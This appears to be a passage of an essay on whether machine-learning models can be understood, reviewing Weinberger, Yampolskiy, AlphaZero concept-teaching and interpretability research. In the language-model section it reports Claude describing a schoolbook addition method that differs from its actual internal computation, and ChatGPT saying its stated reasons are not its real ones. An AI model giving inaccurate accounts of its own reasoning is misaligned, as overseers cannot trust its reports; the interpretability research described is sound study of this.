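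Opacity is only part of this problem. A printed table that gives points for age and previous arrests ignores extenuating circumstances just as completely as the network does. A judge can hear those circumstances and overrule either one. But a prisoner who can read the table can also object that a particular factor is unfair. If the model is opaque, the prisoner can challenge little except its track record, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that ordinary people cannot be expected to evaluate a model's reliability, since this takes statistical and computational expertise. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) describes the more modest aim of enabling people who use a system to explain the decisions they base on it. The judge would then have to explain the sentence to the prisoner, even though nobody could explain the score.

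Bai (2022), in *The Epistemology of Machine Learning*, takes the opposite side and argues that "machine knowledge" needs no transparency. Bai justifies it on the grounds that the process is reliable, the model may be closer to the truth than people are, and the output is accurate enough to solve practical problems. These reasons add little independent support, because the first closely follows the wording of Smart and colleagues and the second that of Weinberger, though Bai's references include neither. The second is also weak, because a false model can make accurate predictions, as Kelvin's fictitious moons did. Bai then denies that machines are knowers, because they lack self-awareness, but this leaves it unclear who has the machine knowledge. A reliabilist can answer more simply that the doctor has it if she believes the prediction and the model is reliable for patients like hers.

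Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, would not call a prediction that nobody can explain knowledge. For Hila, people can be entitled to trust information from a reliable source, but they know it only if they grasp the grounds for it. This is partly a dispute about the word "knowledge", but Hila also makes an argument that does not depend on the definition. When reliable answers are easy to get, people have less reason to work out the grounds for themselves, and the habit of checking declines across society. Weinberger could safely forget where he had read the date of *Hamlet* because somebody else could trace it. Even where a machine's answer can be traced, that safeguard fails if nobody keeps up the skill of checking.

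## Must these models stay beyond human understanding?

The commenters who objected most directly to the "never" in the title gave mathematical reasons. In the MetaFilter thread, sammyo expected somebody to find theorems that turn hard cases into patterns people can understand, and kitten_hat described what such a theorem might look like. A neural network is a large mathematical object, and mathematicians have many ways of analyzing such objects. For some simple networks with a fixed number of layers, they can already substitute a low-degree polynomial, which is a formula that adds up inputs and products of a few inputs.

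For example, the answers of the small network that detects when exactly one of two inputs is on match the formula x + y − 2xy, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four cases. The second version of that network, whose units represent different things, matches the same formula, so the formula describes what both networks compute, but not how either one does it. The formula is readable only because it is short. For a picture with 784 pixels, even a formula that multiplies at most two different inputs together can have 306,936 of these products. kitten_hat accepted that a decomposition would only be a place to start.

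People can also learn something useful about a network without decomposing it. Diablevert recalled one that recognized dumbbells only when an arm was attached, because nearly every training photograph of a dumbbell included an arm. Anyone could see the mistake in the images of dumbbells that the network generated. Those images reveal very little about the network, but enough to show what was wrong with the training photographs. Opacity therefore comes in degrees, which leaves open whether some of it must always remain.

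### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Yampolskiy argues that some models must stay beyond human understanding because certain decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. He adds that no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions.

In his main argument, Yampolskiy compares explanation to lossless compression, which shrinks a file so that a computer can restore the original exactly. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision. No lossless method can shrink every file. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings (four with two digits, two with one, and the empty string), so at least two of the eight would have to share a compressed version, and nobody could tell which was the original. The same holds at any length,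 and fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten or more digits. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation that is both simpler and complete. An AI that made only explainable decisions would sometimes have to pass over the best one.

The count is correct, but it covers all possible strings, and trained networks are not a random sample of them. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself, has millions of weights. The rules of chess, the training program and the starting point of its random number generator determine them all, and all three fit in a much smaller file. In principle, someone could use that file to rerun the training and recover the network exactly. The file would still not explain the network's moves, so a network can be both highly compressible and hard to understand. Yampolskiy himself quotes researchers who warn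 that the usual measure of compressibility does not capture how hard something is to understand.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true statements about numbers have no proof within a given system of axioms. This argument is even weaker, because a network's output is the result of a finite calculation, which anyone with enough time can check step by step.

He is more convincing about the limits of human attention. A chess program might justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three possible replies to each move before the last, the proof covers 177,147 lines of play, more than any player can hold in mind. But a player who sees that the enemy king has no defenders left may understand the sacrifice well enough.

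Yampolskiy would not accept this, since he sees "a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it". The size of that difference depends on what the explanation leaves out. In his example, a bank refuses a mortgage on the basis of a hundred facts. Suppose it refuses whenever the applicant's score falls below zero, and that debts take off 60 points, missed payments take off 30, and the other 98 facts can add at most 50. The debts and missed payments then guarantee a refusal, so an explanation that mentions only them is incomplete but reliable. If the other facts could add 200 points, the same explanation would be misleading. Weinberger wrote in 2023 that an explanation "only has to be accurate enough for the task that motivates it". That is a better standard than complete accuracy, which would rule out nearly every explanation in science.

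### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

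When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a set of weights on that list, most of them zero, so that the weighted sum measures how strongly the concept is present. They compared the line of play chosen by AlphaZero's search with lines it had rejected. They then looked for weights that gave consistently higher sums along the chosen line, or consistently lower ones if the plan was to avoid something.

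Most of the candidate concepts this produced were no use for teaching. To test each concept, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because they fit AlphaZero's games no better than human games, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

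Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because only four players took part and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would have helped rule this out. The researchers did run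 that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of a concept.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks a knight with a bishop, and when Black chases the bishop away with a pawn, it retreats to a square it could have reached in one move. A grandmaster had moved the bishop there directly. But the pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved.

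This explanation uses ordinary chess terms that anyone who plays can follow. The researchers could not put the concept itself into words, meaning whatever this puzzle has in common with the others that share its weights. The grandmasters had partly learned to apply something that nobody could state, which may be closer to O'Reilly's ball-catching than to the shared, traceable knowledge that concerned Weinberger. Their learning does show that a machine can produce a concept that is new to the best human players but still within their reach. It is little evidence about the rejected candidates, some of which may be beyond anyone's reach.

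### Reading part of a language model

Chess players learned from AlphaZero's examples, but researchers who study language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, have tried to read the computation directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single unit in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute with many more units, called features, most of which respond to something a person can name. They then traced which features influenced which others.

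The researchers gave the model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active and led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the intermediate step of identifying the state.

To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate the sum and another to work out that it ended in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. Weinberger raised the same problem in a September 2025 KMWorld column, *Conversation With an AI About Knowledge*, where he asked ChatGPT whether the reasons it offers for a statement are the reasons it made the statement. ChatGPT said they are not, but by that account its own answer is weak evidence about how it works. The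 addition experiment is much better evidence. It also counts against calling the computation alien, because the model's real method was unfamiliar but can be described in one sentence.

The method has large limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it covered a fraction of what the model had done. The substitute may also reach the same answer by a different route, and the method does not explain what determines which earlier words the model draws on. Anthropic reported that analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work. So this research shows only that some of a large model's computation is readable.

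### Understanding the result instead of the model

In some fields people don't need an explanation of the model, because its output includes the justification. A recent example is the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary space moves almost everything but keeps its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space) must also map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample.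 An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Nobody needs to know why the model tried that construction, because the justification is the proof, which mathematicians can read. Weinberger's premise that the justification lies in the model is therefore false here. Eamon Duede's defence of opaque models in science relies on the same distinction between how researchers arrive at an idea and how they justify it.

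An opaque model can also help people find a proof of their own. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a network to predict a property of knots called the signature from a list of geometric measurements. Its success suggested that the signature and the measurements were related. The researchers tested which measurements affected the network's output most and narrowed the list to three. Mathematicians then guessed a formula, found counterexamples, corrected it and proved the new version. They needed to know only which measurements mattered most to the prediction, and the proof does not rely on the network.

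Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that when a prediction can't be proved, such as that a patient will fall ill, the main obstacle to understanding is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world. She calls this link uncertainty. She notes that scientists routinely learn from programs without knowing the details of the code. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and sharply divided neighbourhoods form even when every household would tolerate being in a minority. What people learn from the model depends on whether real households behave this way, not on how the program counts neighbours.

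Sullivan compares a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs with one that guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces. Both are opaque, but doctors have much independent evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, and there is no comparable evidence about faces and orientation. She concludes that only the first model can contribute to understanding, at least until researchers find such evidence for the second.

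This is right about what makes a model trustworthy as a source of understanding, but we still need to look inside the model. Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reply that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding, and that explaining a phenomenon with a network requires understanding the network. Background evidence might tell a doctor that moles matter, but if the network relies on a feature of moles that no dermatologist has noticed, she won't learn what that feature is without finding out what the network responds to.

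### The world as the black box

Weinberger has since written less about the machines and more about the world they describe. Berkman Klein Center's *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding* (2019), a notice of an excerpt from his 2019 book *Everyday Chaos*, already presents machine learning as only one of several tools that confront people with the complexity of everyday life. It adds that people must give up insisting on always understanding how things happen.

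In his 2021 Aeon essay, Weinberger describes two attitudes to inexplicable models. People can tolerate inexplicability as a drawback because the output is useful, or they can treat it as a truth, because the models work by registering particulars that general laws leave out. He prefers the second attitude and concludes that "the world is the real black box". He accepts that models have to generalize, since a model that only memorized its examples would fail on new ones. But their generalizations can be very specific. A pattern of veins in the eye might signal arthritis only if 50 other factors have particular values, and people can apply such a rule only by running the model.

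Weinberger was not sure he had got this right. In *Dust Rising*, on Joho the Blog, he writes that about a dozen people read drafts of the essay and none entirely agreed with it.

"A Plea for Inexplicability" is less absolute than the 2017 title. Weinberger supports work on making models interpretable, and compares himself to someone who wants to preserve wilderness but doesn't oppose environmentally friendly housing. He expects interpretability to become more effective against bias, though perhaps not effective enough for increasingly complex models. He also grants that some explanations just haven't been discovered yet, so "never" no longer applies to every opaque model.

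The remaining claim, that inexplicability is a property of the universe, is inconsistent with Weinberger's own argument that explicability is no more a property of the universe than being edible is. Presumably he means that whether something is edible depends on who is eating. But then whether it is inedible depends on the eater too, and by the same reasoning, whether something is inexplicable depends on who wants the explanation. Weinberger's examples fit this view better than his conclusion does. He says that the causes that bring a particular group of strangers to a crosswalk are fully determinate but too tangled for people to unravel.

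Predictive success doesn't show that the world lacks a simpler account, and in one respect it suggests that there is one. Fifty yes-or-no factors have about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and records of ten million patients would cover fewer than one in 100 million of them. A model that predicts well for new patients can't have learned each combination separately, so it must have found regularities that carry over from one to another. A world made only of unrelated particulars would have no such regularities, though the ones the model found may still be too complicated for people to understand.

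Sometimes a simpler account exists but the model hasn't learned it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it further to output the forces on the planets, and looked for formulas that fit its answers. The formulas they found made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Someone who had only this network might conclude that orbits are too complex to be described by a simple law. To support Weinberger's claim about a particular subject, researchers would have to search hard for a simple model and show that every one they tried predicted worse. Even then, a simple model that nobody had tried might predict just as well.

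Weinberger's argument about knowledge has also softened in places. In the undated *Knowledge in the Age of AI*, he notes that Socrates wanted people to understand their justifications as well as have them, which the output of machine learning doesn't allow. He predicts that people will change their idea of knowledge as they come to depend on this output, rather than arguing that it meets the old definition.

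Weinberger's 2025 columns show no sign that he had retracted his view. The summary of the July column in KMWorld's list describes knowledge as "contextual in every possible way", and in September he was more interested in AI as a partner for testing ideas. In May 2026, in KMWorld's *A Glorious Victory for KM!*, he still described the models as "too complex for us to understand", and called it liberating to accept that the world overwhelms human consciousness. His new book, *Beautiful Particulars*, came out that autumn. According to KMWorld's *The Meaning of ‘A Thing’* (2026), it presents AI as a way of seeing things as defined by their differences rather than by what they have in common. That idea could hold even if researchers learned to read every model, since a readable model might still show that the differences matter.
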